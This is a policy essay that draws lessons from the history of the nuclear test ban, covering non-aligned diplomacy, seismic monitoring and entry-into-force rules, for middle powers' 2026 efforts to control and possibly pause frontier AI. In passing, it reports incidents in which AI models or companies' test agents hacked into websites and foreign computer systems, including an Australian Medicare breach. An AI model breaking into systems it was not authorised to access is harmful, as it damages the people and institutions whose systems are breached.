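Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric nuclear tests, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). Fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosions, was a clear example of a spillover. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to the death of one of the crew. Within weeks India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing.

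The testing powers harmed their own people too. A 2001 study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Foreign opinion also mattered to President Eisenhower, who complained to his advisers in 1954 that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He thought a moratorium would improve the country's image.

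In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under pressure to respond. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn and began to negotiate. The halt lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis.

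### The memorandum of the eight

The American government didn't think countries without nuclear weapons should take part in the decision on a test ban. In the October 1961 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Rusk wrote that the "proper road" to a ban was a treaty "among the countries that can test nuclear devices". He expected to be in the minority at the United Nations, and in November the General Assembly passed an Indian resolution against all testing by 71 votes to 20. The Soviet Union and the Western nuclear powers voted against it and went on testing.

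The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which first met in Geneva in March 1962, gave other countries a more regular part in the talks. Eight of its members belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). But the United States and the Soviet Union were its permanent co-chairmen, and they handled the test ban with Britain in a three-member subcommittee.

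The three disagreed about inspections. The Western powers wanted international inspectors to visit places where instruments couldn't distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet government regarded this as spying. On 16 April the eight proposed a compromise, which is among the documents in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen* (1962):

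1. Existing national observatories, with some new ones if necessary, would watch for explosions.
2. A small commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would process the data.
3. If the commission couldn't explain an event, the country where it happened would have to supply the facts, and "could invite" the commission to visit.
4. The commission would report its assessment, and each party would decide for itself what to do about the treaty.

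The Soviet government accepted the memorandum as a basis for further talks, and the Western powers accepted it as "one of the bases". Both sides could accept it because its third point was vague. Soviet diplomats thought a country could decline to invite the commission, American diplomats said this was a misreading, and the eight did not say which side was right.

In private the Americans took the memorandum less seriously. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* of May 1962, they had been "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". They also advised relating any new American proposal to the memorandum, "at least superficially". According to United Nations minutes, a delegate later claimed that the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation". That seems generous, since the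 eight had changed what the powers discussed but not what they would accept. Amir hopes that middle powers can draft what rivals would never propose to each other. They would face the same difficulty, since both sides may be able to sign a text only because they interpret it differently.

### The partial ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspections, although the two sides ended up only a few visits a year apart. American officials had been prepared to accept eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy would consider five or six, but Khrushchev offered two or three. In July 1963 the three powers gave up on a complete ban and agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where none of them needed inspectors. They negotiated the text in Moscow without the eight non-aligned states.

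Burr and Montford list world opinion and pressure from allies among the concerns behind the American position. They also describe the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Kennedy's wish to stop China from getting the bomb. It is hard to say how much the non-nuclear states contributed to the ban, but the three powers had strong reasons of their own.

The treaty ended most of the fallout, but underground testing became routine. Much of the public pressure for a complete ban faded once the visible harm to other countries ended. Something similar could happen with AI. An agreement that kept companies' test agents out of foreign computer systems would remove Australia's most obvious grievance but still allow companies to develop more capable agents.

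France and China didn't sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and continued to test in the atmosphere. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its tests in the Pacific. France announced the next year that it would test only underground, and the court treated this as a binding promise. France had already been preparing to test underground, so the case probably hastened the change rather than caused it.

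### Twenty years of seismology

A complete ban still depended on detecting underground explosions, and governments that wanted to keep testing had a motive to understate how well this could be done. After an American underground test in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismic signals had been detected no more than 400 km away. It corrected the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested, according to *The GSE Story* by the Italian seismologist Console (2025).

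Console was a member of the Group of Scientific Experts, which did much of the work on detection. Two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, had left a 1973 expert meeting convinced that occasional meetings would achieve little. Sweden proposed a standing group in 1976, and the Geneva disarmament conference set it up that July. Its first two chairmen were Swedish, and its scientific secretary was Norwegian. American and Soviet scientists took part, as did others from countries such as Egypt, India, Japan and Peru. Sweden also offered to host an international data centre, according to United Nations minutes.

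The group's task was to work out how a monitoring system would operate, and it left others to decide whether to ban tests. It ran three large trials, mostly using natural earthquakes. The first collected reports from 37 countries, according to Romney, Huszar and colleagues in *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*.

| Trial | What the countries exchanged | Where scientists analysed it |
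|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly short summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, over weather services' communication lines | Experimental international centres |
| 1991 | Summaries and full recordings, over faster links | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Data from over 200 facilities, eventually including sound and radioactivity | A prototype centre in Arlington |

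More than 50 countries took part in the third trial, and the prototype centre catalogued 99,212 events. The centre's software then moved to Vienna to run the real network.

Formal negotiations on a complete ban began only in 1994, almost 18 years after the group's first meeting. The experts couldn't make governments want a treaty, and the superpowers carried out hundreds of tests while the group worked. But when governments wanted one, they had a tested design for the seismic network and scientists from many countries who trusted it.

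The United States paid for much of this, including NORSAR, a large array of seismometers in Norway. After the Cold War, researchers compared NORSAR's recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that the array "had them all", according to PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute.

### An offer to monitor

In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania launched the Six-Nation Initiative for nuclear disarmament. In October 1985 they asked Reagan and Gorbachev to stop testing for 12 months and offered to help arrange third-party verification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). Gorbachev had already halted Soviet tests that August. Reagan didn't join him, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. The six were still asking for an end to testing in January 1988, when they proposed that the United Nations monitor a ban (NZPA-Reuter's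 *Disarmament call*).

Karamouzi, who has studied the initiative, argues that the six influenced the debate on disarmament and, at times, decisions. In January 1985, an Indian official claimed that the six deserved at least minimal credit for the resumption of superpower arms talks, though his main evidence seems to have been the timing. Neither superpower accepted their offer on testing, but it was practical, since a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986.

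Testing stopped mainly for domestic reasons. The site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, closed in August 1991 after 456 tests and a large local protest movement. Kazakhstan was still a Soviet republic, but its leaders controlled the land the tests needed. The United States last tested in September 1992, just before a congressional moratorium took effect.

### How India blocked the treaty and Australia revived it

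Non-nuclear states had their best opportunity to press for a test ban in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal. The nuclear powers wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely and needed a majority of its members to agree, which gave the non-nuclear states leverage. As part of the bargain, the renewal conference set a 1996 deadline for finishing a comprehensive test ban, although the Clinton administration wanted a ban anyway.

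Representatives of more than 40 nations negotiated the test ban treaty in Geneva for almost three years, according to *Cheaters beware* (Dahlman, Mackby and colleagues, 2002). Jaap Ramaker, a Dutch diplomat, chaired the final year of negotiations and wrote the compromise draft. The conference could adopt the draft only by consensus. India refused because the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament and because the treaty could not take effect without India's ratification.

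The talks ended without agreement in August 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026), a history by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no country had a veto. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya voting against.

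The five recognised nuclear powers already supported the text, so Australia did not have to coerce anyone. It found a way around a procedural obstacle, and aroused less suspicion in doing so than Washington or Moscow would have. The same manoeuvre would achieve much less for an AI treaty that the United States or China opposed.

### How the monitoring network works

The treaty provides for 337 facilities in 89 countries:

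- 170 seismic stations, which record waves travelling through the ground
- 11 hydroacoustic stations, a small number because sound travels so far in the oceans
- 60 infrasound stations, which pick up the very low-pitched sound of explosions in the atmosphere
- 80 radionuclide stations, which test the air for radioactive particles and, at half of them, for xenon gas that can leak from an underground test
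- 16 laboratories, which examine the samples.

The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna. Analysts there compare when the same waves reached different stations to work out where the waves started. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault and usually produces stronger surface waves for the same initial pulse. The centre gives member states its analysis and the raw data, and they decide whether anyone has cheated. This division of labour is close to the one the eight proposed in 1962.

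Once the treaty is in force, a member could also request an on-site inspection, which would need 30 votes on a 51-country council. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China could block an inspection.

Only eight countries have carried out nuclear tests, and their territory isn't enough for a global monitoring network. Weak signals fade with distance and xenon drifts with the wind, so the network needs stations near possible test sites, on remote islands and in the southern hemisphere. A country with no nuclear scientists can therefore contribute simply because of where it is.

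North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, when the network was just over half built. The explosion had a force of less than a kiloton, but more than 20 of the seismic stations recorded it, and member states received a first estimate of its time, place and size within about two hours. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea, which helped show that the explosion had been nuclear.

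American aircraft had already collected radioactive debris near North Korea, so the United States didn't need the Yellowknife data. Other governments benefited more because they didn't have to trust American intelligence, three years after the invasion of Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

### A dispute at the edge of detection

The network is less reliable at detecting very small explosions. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that data from Kazakhstan showed a secret Chinese nuclear test in June 2020 (Tandon 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). China denied it. Robert Floyd, the Australian who runs the treaty's organisation, said its monitors had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test but could detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

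The event had a magnitude of 2.75. For hard rock, seismologists estimate magnitude as roughly 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y), where Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. That gives

Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75) ≈ 0.005 kilotons,

or about 5 tonnes. But a bomb in a large underground cavity can shake the ground as weakly as one up to 70 times smaller, so the same signal could have come from nearly 400 tonnes. The United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise such muffled tests, according to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

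Yeaw called the treaty "basically a fig leaf" if its monitors couldn't detect tests from which a nuclear power could still learn something. He has a point about the smallest tests. But Floyd's answer also gave other governments a reason not to immediately accept the accusation, which Washington was using to justify testing of its own.

### The rule that kept the treaty out of force

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These are the countries that took part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia, among others, wanted to be sure that the treaty would bind India, Pakistan and Israel, but the rule allowed any of the 44 to stop it from taking effect.

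Requiring every named state to ratify is demanding even when most are willing. If each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10%. If any 40 were enough, the chance of meeting the requirement would be about 93%.

In practice even 40 would have been too many. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine missing ratifications:

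- The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither.
- Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty, which had 188 signatories (Persico, 2026, *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*). Every state in the Pacific, a region with more reason than most to oppose nuclear tests, had then ratified the treaty, but Tonga's ratification brought it no closer to taking effect.

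An easier rule would have brought the treaty into force years ago and allowed inspections among its members, but it would not have bound the United States, China or Russia while they stayed out. The rule is therefore a smaller problem than the refusal of the most important countries to ratify.

Even so, countries almost stopped testing. They had carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The most recent test was in September 2017. In January 2026 the period since that test became the longest without one since 1945, as Lendon reported in *Good news* (2026).

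The halt in nuclear testing now looks fragile. President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and President Putin ordered preparations a week later. Neither the United States nor Russia had announced a test by September 2026. The monitoring organisation is also short of money. In August the European Union complained of a flat budget and unpaid contributions, and the monitoring network was still incomplete, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*.

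### A treaty with none of the nuclear powers

Non-nuclear states avoided vetoes when they wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing the weapons as well as testing them. UN member states adopted it in July 2017. It took effect in January 2021, after 50 ratifications, but no nuclear-armed country has joined.

The treaty had 75 parties by its first review conference, which ended in December 2026. Another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states did, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The president of a campaign group for the treaty credited the conference with a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a more generous French compensation law. Both came within days of the meeting, but that is only weak evidence that the conference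 caused them. The parties also agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of money.

Campaigners hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable. So far it has had no obvious effect on the number of warheads. An AI treaty signed only by countries without frontier developers would begin in much the same position, unless its members also controlled something that developers needed.

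### Where non-nuclear states changed the outcome

Judging the influence of non-nuclear states means guessing what would have happened without them. The guesses below are most uncertain for the 1963 ban and the French tests.

| Episode | Probable outcome without non-nuclear states | Their part |
|---|---|---|
| Partial ban, 1963 | A similar treaty, perhaps somewhat later | Mainly supporting |
| End of French atmospheric tests, 1974 | The same change, probably later | Changed the timing |
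| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–1996 | A later treaty or weaker verification | Changed the outcome |
| Six-Nation Initiative, 1984–1989 | Much the same | Supporting |
| Adoption of the complete ban, 1996 | Possibly no adopted text | Changed the outcome |
| Halt in American and Russian tests since the early 1990s | Much the same at first | Mainly supporting |
| Prohibition treaty, 2017 | No treaty, but similar nuclear arsenals | Created the treaty, with little effect on the weapons |

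In the two clearest successes, the nuclear powers were or became willing to accept a ban, and other countries supplied what they lacked: a tested monitoring system in one case and a way past India's veto in the other. Appeals and offers achieved little when a superpower still wanted to test.

### What carries over to AI

AI training runs are harder to detect from abroad than nuclear tests. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the whole planet, and no government can stop them at its border, so Norway could monitor Soviet tests from its own soil. It couldn't monitor a training run in Virginia that way, because a distant observer mostly can't tell a training run from other computing.

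A closer precedent is a project that Britain and Norway began in 2007 on how to verify the dismantling of warheads. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear power and British officials played the inspectors. The two countries also worked on an "information barrier", a device that measures a warhead but shows only whether it matches the owner's declaration. Data-centre inspections would need something similar to keep the models secret.

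The Group of Scientific Experts is the easiest part of the test-ban effort to imitate. Governments could start trial inspections on university computing clusters in countries such as Canada and Japan before the United States or China agreed to anything. Brazil and Norway proposed a similar standing group for nuclear disarmament in 2024, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). An AI group would have to work much faster than the original group's seismologists, who took eight years to hold their first large trial.

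Pausing AI would also require a larger sacrifice than ending nuclear tests did. The United States had already carried out 1,030 nuclear tests and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, and the tests earned no revenue. A frontier developer that pauses gives up expected revenue, and its government may give up a military advantage. The nuclear powers' restraint is therefore weak evidence that the United States and China would accept a pause on AI.

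For an AI pause, requiring ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's chip production and large clusters would be safer than naming the required states, as the 44-state rule does. Many countries would have to help verify the pause, so its drafters might want to name Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and every large host of data centres. Each could then hold up the whole agreement. Under a required share, the pause could begin without a minor holdout, though not without Taiwan.

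## What middle-power governments asked for in 2026: New Delhi, New York and Paris

For decades, non-nuclear states called for an end to nuclear tests. In 2026 middle powers had several chances to make a similar demand about AI, at summits in New Delhi, Paris and Bridgetown and at the UN General Assembly. None of the joint texts from these meetings includes a request for a pause. But over the year, many governments that had talked mainly about access to AI began asking for independent tests of frontier models, and some wanted a new international institution that could one day help run a pause.

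### New Delhi: access first

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February, the first in its series of global summits to be held in the global South. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. The declaration was not binding and set no limits on frontier developers. It mostly concerned spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary projects, such as a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of the technology.

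This was a reasonable priority for many of the countries there. A government whose schools and hospitals have little access to AI worries about falling behind and might see a pause as a way for rich countries to keep their lead. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes sharp differences over what makes AI risky, particularly between developed and developing countries.

Critics said the middle powers had missed a chance in New Delhi. The European Council on Foreign Relations had hoped that European governments would use the summit to find partners for a "club" of AI middle powers. In January, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had urged middle powers to work together. In June, a policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa was still complaining that little had followed from his speech, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.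 The criticism seems fair about cooperation among middle powers, but the Americans and the Chinese would probably not have endorsed a declaration with real limits on developers.

Lord Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, called for the country to lead on a moratorium. Britain was a plausible choice, since it had hosted the first AI safety summit and a frontier developer is headquartered in London. But a member of the Lords can't commit the government, and the proposals ministers made later that year did not include one.

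### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that leaders of 135 countries mentioned AI in their September speeches to the General Assembly, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Gill linked the growing concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites.

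On 21 September Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a joint statement, nine days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. Støre said that concerns among people at AI companies had prompted it, according to Anews. The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three requests:

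1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

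The request to companies is worded a little oddly, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can make the tests mandatory. The governments that could most easily do so did not sign.

Twenty-two leaders endorsed the statement at the start. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

| Type of country | First endorsers |
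|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Other European countries | Iceland, Moldova, Norway |
| Rich countries elsewhere, except the Gulf | Australia, Canada, Singapore |
| Gulf states | Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates |
| Emerging economies in Africa and Asia | Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye |

All of them are arguably middle powers, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), though the label fits Iceland and Moldova less well. Their circumstances vary. Australia had just learned of the Medicare breach, the Netherlands has the chip-equipment maker ASML, and the Emirates are building one of the largest data-centre campuses outside America. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote on Facebook that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross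 borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The United States and China did not sign. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists Britain, France, Japan and India as absent too. South Korea, Taiwan and Malaysia were also missing, so the first endorsers included few of the countries whose help inspectors would need to track chips. By a rough count, the 20 endorsers produce 15% of the world's output and have 6% of its people. They would fall well short of both thresholds in the treaty that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, even if they all wanted to join it.

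By 20 November the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### Why the Call is not a request for a pause

The Straits Times points out that the signatories do not explicitly suggest slowing AI down. They also leave most of the institution to be worked out later. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds.

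The thresholds are the closest the signatories come to asking for a pause. Suppose governments set one at the point where a model can break into a well-defended hospital network without help. If developers or evaluators found that a model could do this, the institution would call a meeting of states. A pause would require the developer to stop, but the Call doesn't require the states to decide anything or the developer to wait for them. The meeting would also take place after the developer had built the model, and possibly after it had deployed it.

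Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. The agency spends most of its inspection effort on countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, and it has no power to limit American or Russian arsenals. An AI version would have to do nearly the reverse, because the dangerous work is concentrated in the two leading countries.

Still, a pause would need most of the same arrangements, including ways to define capability levels, verify what developers were doing and bring governments together quickly. A government that privately wanted a pause could sign the Call as a first step, and one that would never accept a pause could sign it as a plan for better testing. Both sides could accept the memorandum of the eight non-aligned states in 1962 for a similar reason. This ambiguity makes signatures easier to collect, but it also makes them weak evidence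 of what governments would do if a capability threshold were reached.

### The General Assembly debate

President Trump answered the next day in his own speech to the General Assembly. He dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He had already vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the industry. This is strong evidence for Leicht's view that an American government won't let other countries dictate its AI policy, especially since the Call was mild and its signatories had made no threats.

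China did not endorse the Call either, but it is less opposed to international AI governance. Since July 2025 it has promoted its own plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that emphasizes helping developing countries use AI. On 20 September, China and the United States also discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. China seems more comfortable with arrangements it helps design than with joining those designed by others, and it has not said it would accept limits on its own developers.

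António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came closest to asking for a slowdown. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. The accompanying concrete proposal was more modest, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Gill later described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build up their own safety systems.

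The other leaders wanted quite different things:

- Lula of Brazil attacked the technology companies for "a race with no ethical boundaries" and for bypassing the United Nations. He said it would be unforgivable not to regulate them.
- Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. He also said that the race to build frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part.
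- Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried that AI would deepen inequality. He promised a global AI hub in his country that would apply AI to problems such as climate change and food security.

Lula's speech could support a pause, but his main complaint was about who has power over AI rather than how fast it improves. A pause at today's level would leave that power with those who hold it now. Macron's ambition conflicts with a pause more directly, unless the limit were high enough for Mistral to keep catching up. Lee's position suits South Korea's interests because its memory makers earn more as the industry grows, but his concern about inequality is real for countries that buy AI from abroad.

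On 23 September Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better incident disclosure, similar to what the signatories of the Call had asked for two days earlier. Norway's position was already closer to the companies' than either was to Trump's.

### The Paris Call

Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November, at the start of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration.

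Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counts six governments and ten companies, adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. The numbers rose over the following weeks, and by 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

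Five of the nine governments had also been among the first to endorse the September Call. The other four include France, Japan and Britain, which had been among the most conspicuous absentees in New York. They may have preferred a text that they or an ally had helped to write, or one with weaker demands.

The table compares what the two texts contain.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
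|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory | No general requirement, but developers are to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Independent evaluators | Should have sufficient access to assess risks | Developers support their work "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Results of evaluations | Not mentioned | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository |
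| Common standards | Governments and regional bodies coordinate them | Governments, researchers and developers build a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious ones | Signatories commit to information sharing and early warning, and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Shutting models down | Only a general principle of human control | Developers build mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use |
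| Liability | Not mentioned | Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments offer confidential channels, and developers protect internal researchers who report problems |
| Models anyone can download | Not mentioned | Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards |
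| Help for countries with less expertise | Access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation in every region | Existing networks make methods and results more accessible across regions |
| New international institution | UN members explore one | None |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when AI crosses them | None |
| A pause on development | None | None |

The Paris text is more detailed on several subjects, and its signatories include developers that would have to act. The September signatories could use a word like "mandatory" because they didn't need any developer's agreement. In Paris, the companies accepted outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets them continue much as before.

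The Paris text has no equivalent of the institution or the thresholds, the two parts of the September text that would be most useful for a pause. It does mention "pauses", as one example of how a developer might stop its own model. A company would need such a mechanism to comply with a pause, so the commitment has some value, particularly since it covers training and internal use as well as public release. But each company decides for itself when to use the mechanism. There is no shared level of risk at which they all have to stop, so a company that stopped would still have to worry that its competitors would carry on.

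The liability clause goes further than anything in the September text. It might one day help a country in Australia's position recover its costs, but only after "large-scale damages", and the harm from the Medicare breach was small. The text on incidents has a similar gap because it sets no deadline for reporting. OpenAI could have signed it in June and still waited until September to tell anyone in Canberra.

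### Whether the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the 2025 call for "red lines" on AI, said the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc also notes that it has no shared risk limits, such as the red lines CeSIA had called for.

The criticism is right about enforcement. The declaration has no penalties, and no body checks whether signatories keep their promises. Its toughest sentence commits them to "strict compliance" with rigorous standards that the competent national authorities have set or recognised. But if the authority in a developer's home country sets no standard, there may be nothing to comply with. The declaration doesn't make clear whether a French or Canadian standard would count for a model trained in California.

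The better defence of the Paris Call is that it could be a basis for national law. A government can write a publishing format or a reporting channel into legislation more quickly once the main developers have accepted the idea. Bengio's organisation LawZero supported the declaration, and Bengio is concerned about the risks. But two of the largest developers hadn't signed, so its voluntary commitments did nothing to restrain them.

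Several groups wanted governments to go much further. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the September calls for pacing and coordination but asked every country to introduce four measures at once:

- licences that developers must obtain before building a system and again before releasing it
- liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
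- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement
- exclusion from the market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

Only the halt is a pause in the ordinary sense, and it would cover particular capabilities. A strict licensing system could have a similar effect. If developers had to guarantee before training that a system would be controllable, and nobody knew how to do that, no regulator could approve the training run. Most countries couldn't impose a halt or a licence on an American laboratory, but they could apply the other two measures to companies that do business on their territory.

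More than 60 civil society organisations and experts also asked for a moratorium in September, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He thought the EU and the American government could soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. Such enforcement would work better against break-ins than against developers who obey the law but still lose control of a model.

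### How far these governments want a pause

None of these texts records a government as wanting a pause, but some governments may still want one. A joint statement contains only what its least willing signatory will accept, and the September group ranged from Iceland to the United Arab Emirates, whose plans depend on the AI industry's growth. Leaders may also avoid asking for something they expect Washington to refuse. An adviser at the Ottawa meeting said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the bargaining chips and would need a coalition first.

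Macron, Lula and Lee didn't ask for a pause in their individual speeches either, though they didn't need other signatories to agree to those. Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 summit in June that the United States could lead an AI coalition. Britain warned in November that AI might develop faster than humans could control it, but proposed nothing that would halt it. Most of these governments seem to want frontier AI development to continue, with more testing, faster warnings and a larger share of the benefits for themselves. Some would probably accept a pause if the United States and China agreed on one, but that is a guess, and none of them has said what it would offer in return.

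Their requests could still slow development a little. If a developer must pass two months of independent tests before releasing a model, each release is delayed by two months. But the developer can keep training the next model in the meantime, so the delay mainly affects customers.

Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, supports the more modest approach. He sees little hope at present that the United States and China will agree to a binding treaty on the pace of AI, but thinks a dedicated international standards organisation, modelled partly on the boards that govern global finance, is realistic in the short term. The Call's institution could develop into a similar body. As with banking rules, much would depend on whether countries without a seat adopted the standards anyway.

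### Making market access depend on safety tests

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggested in October how middle powers could back their requests with some pressure, in a Project Syndicate article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They don't expect voluntary commitments to be enough. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa to join the EU in letting a company sell AI in their combined market only if it meets agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities, strengthen their safety research institutes and set up common systems for monitoring incidents.

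The combined market matters because a company can abandon one country more easily than a dozen. If Brazil alone required a three-month test, developers might release their models there late or not at all, and Brazilian firms would complain to their government. If the EU, India and Japan required the same test, a developer would lose far more by staying away, and it could satisfy them all with one set of results. Shared laboratories would also let South Africa rely on tests it couldn't afford to run alone.

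How much this affects the frontier depends on what the rule covers. Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $40 billion a year, a quarter of it from the coalition's members, and the tests take three months. Delaying the launch only in the coalition would cost the developer $2.5 billion, while delaying it everywhere would cost $10 billion. The developer would therefore launch elsewhere immediately, and the rule would protect members only from untested AI in their own countries.

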